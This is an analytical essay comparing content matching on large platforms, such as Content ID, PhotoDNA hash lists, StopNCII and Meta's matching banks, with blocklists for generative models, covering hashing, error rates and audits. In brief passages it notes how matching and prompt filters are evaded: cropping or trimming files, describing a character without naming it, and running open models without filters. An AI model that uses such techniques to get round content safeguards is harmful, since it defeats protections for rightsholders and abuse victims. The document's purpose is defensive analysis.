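# What Content Matching on Large Platforms Teaches About Blocklists for Generative Models

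## How content matching works and where a generator can apply a list

Content matching automatically compares uploaded files with a database of files that someone has already identified. Large platforms use it to find copies of songs and films, images of child sexual abuse, terrorist videos, and intimate pictures posted without the subject's consent. The database is called a matching list, and each item on it is an entry. An entry may include data such as the owner's name or the countries where the owner holds rights.

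Generative models produce new images, video, sound or text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Their developers have also begun to keep blocklists, which name the characters, people, styles and kinds of image that a model should not produce. A film studio may well want its characters on both a platform's matching list and a developer's blocklist, and the two lists can look very similar. How much platforms' long experience with matching can help developers depends on what each list contains and how software decides that something falls under an entry.

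### From submission to action

A matching system works in four steps. Somebody submits an entry, software reduces it to a short code, the platform compares every upload with the codes on its list, and a match leads to some action.

Who submits entries depends on the list. On YouTube, copyright owners submit reference files, which are the recordings or videos whose copies they want to find. Specialist organisations compile the lists of child abuse images after their staff have looked at each picture. For intimate images, the person in the picture submits the entry.

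The short code is a hash. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the UK communications regulator, distinguishes two kinds. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash gives similar codes to similar-looking images, so a copy usually still matches after someone resizes it, saves it in another format or adds a small logo. Fingerprints apply the same idea to audio and video. A fingerprint is a compact description of a recording that still matches after small changes to the file.

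In Ofcom's simplified example, software turns a photograph grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid of squares. It averages the brightness inside each square, then writes 1 if the square is brighter than the average of all 25 and 0 if it is darker. The digits, read row by row, form the hash, in this case 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. The example was inspired by aHash, which uses an eight-by-eight grid and so produces 64 digits. More robust functions compare neighbouring squares, break the image down into waves, or use a neural network.

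To compare two such hashes, software counts the positions at which they differ. Suppose someone reposts the photograph with a logo in one corner and two of the 25 digits flip. The distance is then 2/25, or 0.08. The platform has chosen a threshold, ε, and declares a match if any entry on the list lies within it:

distance(hash of upload, hash of entry) ≤ ε

The reposted photograph matches at a threshold of 0.10 but not at 0.05. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures, and no setting is right for every purpose. A platform may prefer a high-recall setting, which finds as many of the true copies as possible but produces more false alarms. Ofcom's *draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* lists such a setting among the factors a platform should weigh when deciding how many matches people need to check.

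Matching music and film also involves deciding how much of a work has to match. YouTube lets rightsholders set rules based on the length or percentage of the upload that matches, the share of the reference file that appears in it, and whether the sound, the picture or both match. A record label could ignore a video that plays a few seconds of a song and claim one that plays half of it.

Hashes from different functions are not comparable, and Ofcom knew of no way to convert a database from one function to another. Changing functions therefore requires rehashing the original files, which a platform may no longer have or may not legally keep. According to *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*, by the Tech Coalition, an industry body for child safety, two non-profits rehashed more than 220,000 known abuse videos so that Google's and Meta's systems could use the hashes.

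The last step, separate from matching, is to choose what happens to the upload. YouTube's *How Content ID works* lists three options for copyright owners: block the video, run advertisements on it and collect revenue, or track its viewing figures. Owners can choose differently for each country. Blocking is uncommon. *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* (Grosse Ruse-Khan, 2020) cites Google's figure that 90% of claims in 2017 placed advertisements on the upload. Companies have no such choice with child abuse images, which they remove and report to the authorities.

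### The main systems

Content ID is YouTube's copyright matching system. It is open only to owners with exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that people frequently upload to the site. When it finds a match, it makes a claim, which asserts rights over the video in the owner's name. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) reported that Content ID made more than 722 million claims in the first half of 2021, over 99% of all copyright actions on the site.

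PhotoDNA is a perceptual hash function that Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009 to find images of child sexual abuse. It remains the most common choice among members of the Tech Coalition. In 2025, 37 members reported using it and 13 reported using PDQ, which Meta released as open source. A hash function needs a list of known hashes to match against, and two organisations supply the best-known lists. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the American clearinghouse for reports of abuse. Its analysts review an image or video at least three times before they add its hash, and at the end of 2025 it shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) does similar work in Britain. The IWF's *All-time hash data* reports 3,224,085 hashes on its list at the end of 2025,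 all from images and videos graded by human assessors.

NCMEC's figures also show that looking for copies is useful, because many of the files companies report are duplicates. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images reported to it in 2025 were unique, and only 28% of the 26.3 million videos were. A hash list cannot find a new picture of abuse, so companies also use classifiers (programs trained to recognise a kind of content) and signals from users' behaviour, as the Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* explains.

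The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit that technology companies founded in 2017. Its members share hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material through a common database. At the end of 2024, the database held about 2.3 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts, according to GIFCT's annual review (2025). Each member decides under its own rules what to do about a match. AI developers have begun to take part. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic among the seven platforms that joined that year.

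StopNCII serves adults who fear that someone will post, or has already posted, intimate images of them. The British charity SWGfL developed it with Meta. The person's phone or computer computes the hash, and the image never leaves the device. Participating platforms receive the hash, compare uploads with it and review any matches. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reported that the service covered two million images in November 2025. In May 2026, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommended that certain services match uploads against StopNCII's database or one at least as good.

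According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, cropping a picture or adding a filter may prevent a match. Video matching is easier to defeat because the service uses MD5, which GIFCT classes as a cryptographic hash for exact matches. Trimming a second off a video creates a file that the list does not cover.

### Match errors and entry errors

A matching system can go wrong in two quite different ways, and the remedy for one does nothing for the other.

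A match error occurs when the system matches an item to a list entry for different content. Ofcom reproduces two photographs that look nothing alike but have the same hash under Apple's NeuralHash function. Nobody had tampered with either picture. If one of them were on a list, a platform would flag anyone who uploaded the other. Images with large areas of a single colour are especially prone to such errors, so PDQ calculates a quality score that identifies them.

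An entry error occurs when the system correctly matches material that should not have been on the list. Suppose a film company makes a documentary containing public-domain newsreel footage and delivers the whole film as its reference file. YouTube's *Best practices for references* tells owners to exclude such segments from matching. If the company forgets, a teacher who later uploads the same newsreel will receive a claim. Because the footage is the same, a better fingerprint or a different threshold would not have prevented the claim.

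Anyone who can compare the two files can usually spot a match error, but spotting an entry error takes outside knowledge, such as who owns the footage, when the rights ran out, or whether the person in a picture agreed to its publication. Entry errors are even harder to spot in hash lists, because a hash does not reveal what it stands for, and an outsider cannot ask to see the original where possessing it is a crime. The UK's *draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice* partly address this by defining a verified hash as one that someone had determined to be of intimate image abuse when it entered the database, and every other hash as unverified. Hashes that people make at home on StopNCII seem to belong in the unverified group, since no one else has seen the picture.

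### Copies and concepts

The matching described so far finds copies by measuring how close an upload is to a particular file on the list. The hash describes the picture but contains no information about what the picture shows. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

A generator's blocklist has to cover what a picture shows, so its entries are concepts: a person, a character, a style or a type of content that a model can depict in countless ways. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies cartoon, film and video game characters and describes them as "like general concepts that can appear in many poses, sizes, and variations". If a user asks for Nintendo's Mario on a bicycle, drawn as a medieval woodcut, the result may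 not resemble any existing file. The blocklist entry is only a name, with no reference file to match against, so a person or a system must decide what the name covers.

That decision has no agreed measure. He et al. point out that courts judge infringement case by case, which rules out a universal numerical test. They instead ask the narrower question of whether a person would recognise the picture as the character. This is sensible, but two people may disagree about a parody or a stout plumber in a green cap.

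Entry errors carry over to blocklists fairly easily. A list that bars a character whose copyright has expired contains the same kind of error as in the example of the documentary and its newsreel. Match errors are harder to identify because the entry is a concept, which can't be compared directly with an output. We have to decide where the concept ends before we can say that the system blocked something outside it.

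### Four places to apply a list

An image generator learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures, and what it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine what it draws. It then turns a user's prompt into a picture. A developer who has put Mario on a blocklist can act on the training data, the prompt, the finished picture or the weights.

**Training data.** The developer can remove pictures of Mario before training starts. Developers already filter some kinds of content this way. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses as a comparison a version of Stable Diffusion whose makers had filtered its training set for sexual images, and in 2025 Amazon's AI services sent NCMEC more than 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse material in training data. A hash list would help remove known pictures of Mario but would miss the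 fan drawings, the toys and the children in costume. Searching captions for his name would miss every picture whose caption leaves it out. *VisualErase* (2026) notes that exhaustive filtering of web-scale collections remains difficult. A developer who adds a character to the list after training also has to train again.

**Prompts.** Screening the prompt takes less computation, and it can start the day an entry goes on the list. When He and colleagues asked OpenAI's DALL·E 3 for Mario by name, it refused with a content policy message. DALL·E also rewrites prompts, replacing a name with a more generic description. But a model can draw a character without being given its name. The words "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce Mario consistently, and one open model drew about 48% of the 50 characters in the study from descriptions without names, compared with about 60% from the names themselves.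 The most effective words were those that often appear near a character's name in the captions of a widely used training dataset. Rewriting a prompt can also add words that produce the character. The study's rewritten prompt for Mario still asked for a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls.

Child-safety organisations have for some time kept lists of words as well as lists of files. The IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* describes a list of coded terms that offenders use, some of which mean something entirely different when translated into English. In 2025, companies shared 32,729 keywords and prompts for generative AI through a joint programme, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

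**Outputs.** The developer can check the generated picture before the user sees it. This is the closest option to matching on a platform, because there is a file to check. A perceptual hash would catch a nearly exact copy of a listed image, but a new drawing of Mario would have a different hash, so the check needs a program that recognises the character. He and colleagues used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to measure how often characters appeared, and it agreed with human judges most of the time. They also measured whether the picture still had the general features users wanted, since a generator could avoid drawing Mario by refusing every request, including one for an ordinary plumber.

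**Weights.** Finally, the developer can use concept erasure, which changes the model itself so that it no longer draws Mario whatever the prompt. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) gives the usual motive: prompt filters fail when users rephrase or deliberately attack them. A common approach, set out in *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026), trains the model to respond to the target as it would to a neutral substitute, so that "Mario" might produce an ordinary man in overalls. A second part of the training keeps unrelated concepts stable. *GrOCE* (2025) demonstrates erasure on Snoopy, the Minions and Batman. Downloaded copies of the model keep the change, whereas anyone who runs one on their own computer can leave out the prompt screen and the output check. But Mario shares his moustache, cap and overalls with many other figures, and an edit that weakens the model's ability to draw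 those features may spoil pictures of people who were never on the list.

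## How entries get onto a list and how many are wrong

A record label can add a song to Content ID by declaring that it owns the recording. NCMEC and the IWF list an image only after their analysts have looked at it, while StopNCII accepts hashes from people without anyone else checking the pictures. These differences matter because the software will find copies of whatever is on a list, including entries that should not be there.

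### What copyright owners declare

When a label submits a reference file, it also tells YouTube who owns the recording and in which countries. YouTube has no complete register to check this against, because copyright arises without registration in nearly every country. The label also doesn't seem to have to say when its rights expire, so an entry that was correct at first can keep producing claims after the recording enters the public domain.

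YouTube guards against wrong entries mainly by limiting who can submit them. It has three main copyright tools. Anyone can use a web form to ask for a video's removal. Copyright Match shows people re-uploads of their own videos and lets them decide what to do. Content ID makes claims automatically, and only a few thousand organisations can use it directly. YouTube says it matches rightsholders to a tool according to their needs and resources. Smaller owners, such as independent musicians, often use Content ID through a distributor that submits recordings for many artists at once.

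The limit exists partly because a bad entry can do a lot of damage. A single inaccurate or abusive reference file can cause thousands of claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*, and YouTube has a team that reviews the files for accuracy.

Some bad entries are deliberate, but honest owners make them too. *Takedowns Over Classical Composers Highlight Problems of Automated Content Filtering* (Cox, 2018) describes a NASA video that was in the public domain because NASA is part of the US government. News channels included the video in coverage they uploaded, and Content ID then flagged NASA's original. The channels had made the same mistake as the film company that forgot to exclude its newsreel, and Cox suggests that such mistakes are not especially rare.

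Kaiser, a German music professor, had trouble with both copyright expiry and territory after uploading a video that explained a project and played examples of the music in the background. A claim arrived in less than three minutes, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*. The music was by Biber, a seventeenth-century composer, in a performance first released in 1962. A composition and a recording of it have separate copyrights. Biber's composition was out of copyright, and so was the recording under German law, but recordings of that age can still be under copyright in the United States. A label could therefore have been right to list this recording for the United States and wrong to list it for Germany.

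Kaiser contested the claim, and YouTube soon restored the video. Kaiser then opened a test account called "Labeltest", uploaded excerpts of copyright-free music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner, and received more claims. Some of these may have been match errors, since two orchestras playing the same score sound very alike and Content ID could have mistaken an old recording of Schubert for a new one. We can't estimate how often such claims happen from one professor's uploads.

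### Test uploads to Content ID

Counting disputes does not show the error rate either. Uploaders may be unwilling to complain, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube's First Copyright Transparency Report 2021* (2022) points out. A better method is to upload works whose legal status is known and see which attract a claim. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this in *Out of Tune* with several thousand videos, which they kept private.

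They found the technology advanced but the results poor. Content ID had an over-enforcement rate (videos it wrongly flagged) and an under-enforcement rate (videos it wrongly missed) of 45% each. It also failed to account for regional differences in copyright. Major labels used the system more effectively than independent ones, so their recordings were better protected.

These error rates are high for an advanced system because they measure enforcement rather than matching, so they include errors in entries and missing entries. If Content ID correctly identifies the 1962 Biber recording and claims it in Germany, that still counts as over-enforcement. If someone uploads a new song by a band whose small label has never supplied a reference file, the software has nothing to match it against, and the video passes.

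Bechtold and colleagues attribute the over-enforcement to copyright trolls, who claim rights they do not have, and the imbalances mainly to YouTube's access policies. This weakens the case for restricting access. The restriction leaves some owners unprotected in order to keep out bad reference files, and on these results far too many still get in. An open system might well be worse, though, and an audit of the current system cannot show whether it would be.

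It would also be a mistake to read the audit as finding that 45% of all Content ID claims are wrong. The researchers chose the works in their test, and ordinary uploads contain a different mix. Suppose that out of 1,000 videos, 900 use protected recordings without permission and 100 use recordings that are free. If Content ID wrongly flags 45% of the free ones, it makes 45 wrong claims. If it misses 45% of the protected ones, it still makes 495 correct claims. The share of claims that are wrong is then

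45 / (45 + 495) ≈ 8.3%

With 500 videos of each sort, the same two rates would produce 225 wrong claims and 275 correct ones, so 45% of the claims would be wrong. To calculate the real share of wrong claims from the audit's rates, we would need to know how many uploads use free works.

### Lists that analysts check

In July 2023, NCMEC hired Concentrix, which moderates content for large companies, to check all 538,922 items on its list. These were 325,885 videos and 213,037 images.

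In the audit that Concentrix (2024) describes, nine moderators worked at an NCMEC office in Rochester, New York, from 16 October to 8 December 2023. NCMEC trained them to use its review system but gave them no direction once the audit had begun. Each item went through two independent reviews, in which a moderator decided whether it met the US federal definition of child pornography. The moderators spent between 40% and 65% of their working week looking at the material, with regular breaks, both for their wellbeing and to keep their judgement fresh.

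The moderators confirmed 99.99% of the items, leaving 59 exceptions, or about one in 9,100. Fifty did not meet the federal definition. Another five were cartoons or anime that showed the sexual exploitation of a child but fell outside the definition. Two videos were damaged and would not play, and in two items the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 from the list in less than five business days.

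This list does so much better than Content ID partly because of careful reviewing and partly because its analysts have an easier question to answer. They can usually tell from a picture alone whether it shows the sexual abuse of a child, and the answer does not change with time, whereas listening to a song does not reveal who owns it. The answer for a picture can still depend a little on the country, since the five cartoons failed a test of American law but Britain bans the possession of some drawn images of child abuse.

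The moderators in the audit knew what kind of list they were checking, and they were asked to agree or disagree with a decision that NCMEC had already made. This may have inclined them to agree in doubtful cases, although it could hardly have hidden many innocent pictures. The result applies only to the list they checked. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* explains that NCMEC hosts other sharing arrangements, through which hotlines and platforms supply hashes of suspected abuse material. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing over 20 times as many hashes as there were items in the audit, although one file can have several hashes.

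The IWF, whose assessors grade images by internationally recognised standards, shares its PhotoDNA hashes through NCMEC's platform, according to the IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*. A company can therefore get both organisations' hashes in one place. Concentrix called its audit the first of any list of this kind, so the IWF had no comparable error rate at the time.

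### Hashes of pictures nobody else has seen

StopNCII leaves the checking until after a match. The picture never leaves the user's device, so no outsider sees it unless somebody posts it on a platform and a reviewer there looks at it.

This means that StopNCII cannot know how many of its entries are wrong. A user could submit a press photograph of a politician, and the hash would look like any other. Such an entry does little harm if a reviewer looks at the first match, but it could do a great deal if a platform removed every match automatically. Requiring people to send their intimate pictures to a stranger for checking, however, would put off many of those the service is for. Even a trained analyst could not tell from a picture of an adult whether that person had agreed to its publication.

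NCMEC runs a similar service, Take It Down, for pictures of people taken before they turned 18. It produced more than 166,000 hashes in 2024, according to Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study*. NCMEC supplies some hashes that its analysts have reviewed and others that it has accepted on the submitter's word. Platforms should keep the two separate, so that a reviewer checks a match from Take It Down before the platform penalises anyone for it.

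### How one cartoon spread

Requiring several people to approve an entry does not always keep a bad one out. Meta uses matching lists, called Media Matching Service banks, to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram. Each bank covers a particular rule or part of one. A bank can delete matching posts, place a warning over them or, where Meta has listed an image as harmless, leave them alone. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about content, examines a mistake in one of these banks in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Meta must obey the Board's rulings on individual posts but may reject its wider recommendations.

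In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon in a comment. It imitated the crest of the National Police and showed three uniformed figures with batons who seemed to be kicking and beating a person on the ground. The words on the crest included "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

Facebook removed the comment 16 months later. A reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon into a bank for criminal organisations, and Meta evidently checked old posts as well as new ones against the bank. The comment had three views at the time and nobody had reported it. The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal, now on the grounds that the cartoon broke its rule against inciting violence. After the Board took up the case, Meta concluded that the cartoon had broken no rule and restored the comment, about a month after removing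 it.

Meta had meanwhile removed other people's copies of the cartoon because they matched the one in the bank. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 won. The copies were identical, so the five who lost, apparently including the user in this case, lost only because of which reviewer they got. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, where it could keep matching copies that Meta's reviewers kept finding harmless.

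Meta had safeguards against this. Two reviewers had to agree before an image could enter the bank, and an alert was supposed to flag entries with many successful appeals. The alert for this entry reached an engineering team around the time Facebook removed the comment, but a month later Meta had still not reviewed the entry. Meta did not allow the Oversight Board to disclose the total number of removals, which the Board considered significant even for a company of Meta's size.

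A second reviewer may help less than expected because reviewers' mistakes are probably not independent. Reviewers follow the same instructions, and a parody of a Colombian police crest is likely to confuse anyone who does not know the original. If their mistakes were independent, and each reviewer wrongly approved one harmless image in 20 for the list, two reviewers would both approve one in 400, and three would all approve one in 8,000.

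The number of wrong entries on a list is also a poor guide to how many people they affect. If nobody uploaded the files behind the 59 exceptions on NCMEC's list, those entries harmed no one, while a single wrong entry for a cartoon shared during protests can affect hundreds of people. It therefore makes sense to first check the entries that produce the most matches.

The Board recommended that Meta reassess entries that attract many appeals, many of them successful; limit the time between flagging a mistaken entry for review and removing it; and publish the rate of mistaken entries for each of its content policies.

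In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta accepted the first two recommendations in part. It said more banks would adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This pauses an entry for another review after a small number of successful appeals, if these are a reasonable proportion of the total. For some established banks, staff already removed entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours. If reviewers found an image harmless, they would also move it to an "ignore" bank to prevent further removals.

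Meta refused to publish the error rates. It argued that figures for individual banks could cause confusion, because a later step may correct an earlier mistake. The Colombian case weakens this argument, because the later step was the appeal, which corrected 210 posts without correcting the entry.

Meta made some of the changes. Meta (2023) reported that some banks now required at least three reviewers to agree. It also had alerts for entries that suddenly caused many removals, and it cleaned up its banks periodically. Some teams went through successful appeals by hand to find the entries behind them, which Meta hoped to automate that year. By June 2026, Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* listed the first recommendation as complete, although Meta had agreed to only part of it. The second was still in progress. Meta planned no further action on the third, so there is still no public figure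 to compare with NCMEC's one in 9,100.

### Entries for symbols and characters

Meta also keeps a list of symbols associated with dangerous organisations. This list is closer to a generator's blocklist, since people can draw a symbol in many ways and use it for different purposes. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* concerns three Instagram posts with symbols that hate groups often use but that can also mean something else. The Board asked for a set process for adding symbols, periodic audits, and the removal of symbols that no longer meet the criteria. It also asked for a way to detect sudden increases in the removal of harmless posts, like the one Meta had built after the Colombian case. Meta said in *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* that it was assessing whether such a detection system was feasible.

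A wrong entry does more damage when it covers a concept than when it covers a single image. Meta's mistaken entry caught copies of one cartoon. If a developer put the Colombian police on a blocklist, its model would refuse to draw that cartoon, any other cartoon about them, and a respectful picture of an officer directing traffic. The developer would also have more trouble noticing the mistake, because its users would all have asked for different pictures, whereas Facebook had 215 appeals about the same image.

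For characters, a list also has to account for when and where copyright expires. The early version of Winnie-the-Pooh, for example, is out of copyright in some countries, but the later version is not. A. A. Milne's first book of Pooh stories, with drawings by E. H. Shepard, came out in 1926. US copyright in a book of that age lasts for 95 years after publication, so the book has been out of copyright there since the start of 2022. British copyright lasts until 70 years after the end of the year in which the author died. Milne died in 1956 and Shepard in 1976, so the words come out of copyright there 20 years before the drawings. Disney released its first Pooh film in 1966 and has a separate copyright in whatever it added.

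| Version | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Milne's text, 1926 | Free since 1 January 2022 | Free from 1 January 2027 |
| Shepard's drawings, 1926 | Free since 1 January 2022 | In copyright until the end of 2046 |
| Disney's additions, 1966 | In copyright until the end of 2061 | In copyright |

Suppose a developer has a blocklist for characters under copyright and, at Disney's request, adds "Winnie-the-Pooh" for all users. A teacher in Boston then asks for a pen drawing of the bear as he looks in the 1926 book, and the model refuses. The system has recognised the character correctly, but the refusal is an entry error because the book is in the public domain in the United States. A teacher in London who makes the same request has a weaker complaint, since Shepard's drawings are still in copyright there. If the London teacher wants a new story about Pooh without pictures, the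 entry may be justified only until the end of 2026, when the UK copyright in Milne's text expires.

Deleting the entry would not solve the problem, because many of the pictures of Pooh a model has learned from are probably Disney's, and a user who asks for Winnie-the-Pooh may well get Disney's bear in his red shirt. The developer needs an entry that separates the versions and gives the countries and expiry dates for each. Disney knows what it added in 1966, but it has little reason to point out what it does not own. Somebody else would have to check, and keep checking as copyrights expired.

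A developer may still refuse pictures of Pooh for reasons other than copyright, such as an agreement with Disney or concern about trade marks, which can last indefinitely. It should then record that reason in the entry, because no one can use a copyright date to decide when to remove the entry.

Even a complete entry is useful only if the developer can act on its details, such as where the copyright applies and when it expires. A prompt screen or output check can apply different rules in Boston and London, and the developer can update them when a copyright expires on 1 January. Erasing Pooh from a model's weights removes him for every user in every country, even after the copyright expires.

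## How matches go wrong when a system checks billions of items

Even when every entry on a list is correct, the software will sometimes match one to an unrelated upload. The chance is tiny in each comparison, but a large platform in effect compares every upload with every entry, so the errors add up.

### From rare errors to wrong matches

Suppose a platform receives N uploads and has L entries on its list, and that p is the chance that an upload matches an entry it has nothing to do with. Then

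expected false matches ≈ N × L × p

With one billion uploads, one million entries and a p of one in a trillion, the platform should expect 1,000 false matches.

Whether that is a lot depends on how many real copies there are to find. Precision is the share of all matches that are correct. If the billion uploads include 10,000 copies of listed items and the system detects 90% of them, it makes 9,000 correct matches and

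precision = 9,000 / (9,000 + 1,000) = 90%

If p is ten times larger, there are 10,000 false matches and precision falls to 9,000 / 19,000, or about 47%.

| Chance of a false match per comparison | False matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 trillion | 100 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 10,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 100,000 | 8% |

Precision also falls when real copies are scarce. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as child sexual abuse material, or fewer than three in a million, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). If one unrelated item in a million had matched the list, Microsoft would have had about 9,600 false matches in addition to the 26,000 real ones, and more than a quarter of its matches would have been wrong.

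Very low false-match rates are hard to measure. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested 21 ways of fingerprinting images, including several perceptual hashes. They set their thresholds by comparing about 2.7 billion pairs of unrelated pictures, and the lowest rate they could measure reliably was one false match in 100 million comparisons. A service with ten million entries would need a rate of one in a billion to keep false matches to at most 1% of unrelated uploads.

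### Moving the threshold

Loosening the threshold raises p. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured how many more altered copies a looser threshold finds, using a list of 98,985 product photographs. They altered 2,000 of these in 35 ways each, such as cropping, rotating or adding a caption. With one fingerprint, from the general-purpose image model DINOv2-S, they found 57.1% of the altered copies when they set p at one in 100 million and 61.2% at one in 10 million.

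Suppose a website with this list receives 10,000 altered copies and a million unrelated pictures. The looser threshold would find 410 more copies but produce about 8,900 more false matches, reducing precision from 85% to 38%.

Some fingerprints cannot be made strict enough. With two of the 64-digit hashes in the test, unrelated pictures had identical codes so often that even a threshold accepting only identical codes would have produced more than one false match in 100 million comparisons.

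### Pictures and recordings that resemble each other

Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that the expected number of false matches does not depend on whether the comparisons are independent, so long as p is the true average for the platform's own uploads and list. But a p measured on varied holiday photographs may be far too low for a shopping site, where many pictures look alike. False matches also come in clusters, because a picture that matches one entry by mistake will probably match similar entries too.

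Near-copies in a collection can sharply reduce detection. The product photographs came from Amazon's catalogue, which uses the same artwork on phone cases for different models and shows the same ring with different stones. The researchers removed near-copies like these before their main test. When they left the near-copies in, they needed a much stricter threshold to keep matches among unlisted pictures to 1%, and DINOv2-S found 19.4% of the altered copies instead of 62.5%. No method in that comparison found more than 24%. The music collection included some recordings under two track numbers, and leaving in these duplicates cut detection by Chromaprint, an open-source audio fingerprint, from 70.4% to 36.4%.

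A second check on each match, which compared small details of the upload with the same details in the listed picture, reduced the false matches from 180 but still left 104 among 26,820 searches. To remove every false match from the set they used for tuning, the researchers had to make the check so strict that only 20.6% of altered copies passed. Two phone cases with the same artwork share most of their details, so the software would need to identify them as different products.

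Classical music is especially hard to match correctly because hundreds of musicians may have recorded the same sonata. Berkowitz (2022), in *Classical Musicians v. Copyright Bots*, argues that automated systems cannot tell a new performance of a public-domain work from a recording under copyright. A pianist who uploads a Beethoven sonata therefore faces a much higher risk of a false match than the average for all music, and may receive claims from several labels.

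Berkowitz (2023), in *Algorithmic (In)Tolerance*, used Beethoven's music to measure the false-positive rates of Content ID and Facebook's Rights Manager. Beethoven's compositions are long out of copyright, so a valid claim would normally have to concern a particular recording. Of 29 disputed claims, owners released eight and let the other 21 lapse by not responding within 30 days. No owner defended a claim, though failing to respond does not necessarily concede a mistake. The result is probably weak evidence about pop songs, where a new recording usually sounds less like the original.

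The later audit by Bechtold and colleagues puts more of the blame on wrong entries than on the matching itself.

### What companies reported to the European Commission

Companies that scanned messages and email for child abuse images under a temporary EU law had to report their errors each year. The European Commission published the figures for 2023 and 2024, which cover users in the EU except where a company gave only a global total.

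| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flagged items that reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Actions reversed after appeals, as a share of items acted on |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | Account penalties reversed, as a share of appeals |
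| Microsoft | No figure | No figure | Said it had too little data |

Google's figure is the most useful because it covers only hash matching and is based on human review of what the software flagged. Between 98.9% and 99.5% of its matches were correct. The apparent improvement in 2024 could easily be chance, since there were only 18 errors in one year and 10 in the next. Some of the errors may also be wrong entries in the hash list rather than wrong matches.

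Meta's lower error percentages do not mean that its system was more accurate, because Meta counted an error only if a user appealed and won. If a wrongly accused user gave up, the match counted as correct. In 2023, users appealed about 254,500 of the 3.6 million items. Yubo, a social app for young people, was trying to detect new abuse images and adults grooming children, which is much harder than finding copies.

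These are also percentages of flagged items, so they don't measure the chance that an innocent picture matches. Google did not report how many pictures it scanned, but if it scanned a billion innocent ones to get its 10 errors, the chance for each picture was one in 100 million.

The law that allowed this scanning lapsed on 3 April 2026, before governments and the European Parliament agreed on a replacement, according to The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026).

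### Apple's threshold of 30 matches

In August 2021, Apple proposed to check photographs being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, against known abuse images. Apple knew some innocent pictures would match, so it planned to ignore any account with fewer than about 30 matches.

In the system Apple (2021) describes, the phone would compute a NeuralHash for each photograph, compare it with an encrypted list of hashes, and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Apple's servers could read the results only for matching photographs, and only after the account passed a threshold number of matches. Apple staff would look at low-resolution copies of the matches before closing the account and reporting its owner. To guard against wrong entries, the list would contain only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations working under different governments.

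Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photographs and found three false matches, and it found none in about 500,000 pornographic pictures. To be cautious, it assumed a higher rate of one in a million and set the match threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be less than one in a trillion.

Waiting for several matches greatly reduces the risk of acting on false ones. If each innocent photograph has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, someone with 100,000 of them has nearly a 10% chance of at least one. If false matches are independent, requiring 30 matches would meet Apple's target even for a library of five million photographs.

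Photographs in a personal library are not independent. Suppose someone takes a burst of 40 nearly identical pictures of a nail against a white wall. If one of them matches an entry by mistake, most of the others may match it too, and the chance of passing Apple's threshold could be closer to one in a million than one in a trillion. Apple's wide safety margin allowed for a higher error rate, but not obviously for clusters like this. Its reviewers would probably have caught the mistake, but only by looking at someone's private pictures.

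In a response titled *Revisiting First Impressions*, the privacy researcher Lewis objected that Apple had not disclosed the size of the list or the kinds of photograph in the main test. Both matter. Three false matches against a list of 10,000 hashes would mean a p 100 times as large as three against a list of a million. Lewis also thought 100 million photographs was too small a sample, since WhatsApp users were already sharing 4.5 billion a day in 2017. At Apple's measured rate, 4.5 billion photographs would produce 135 false matches every day.

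The test on pornography was even weaker, although innocent pictures of this kind seem the most likely to resemble something on the list. If the true rate of false matches for such pictures were two in a million, double Apple's cautious assumption, a sample of 500,000 would still contain none more than a third of the time.

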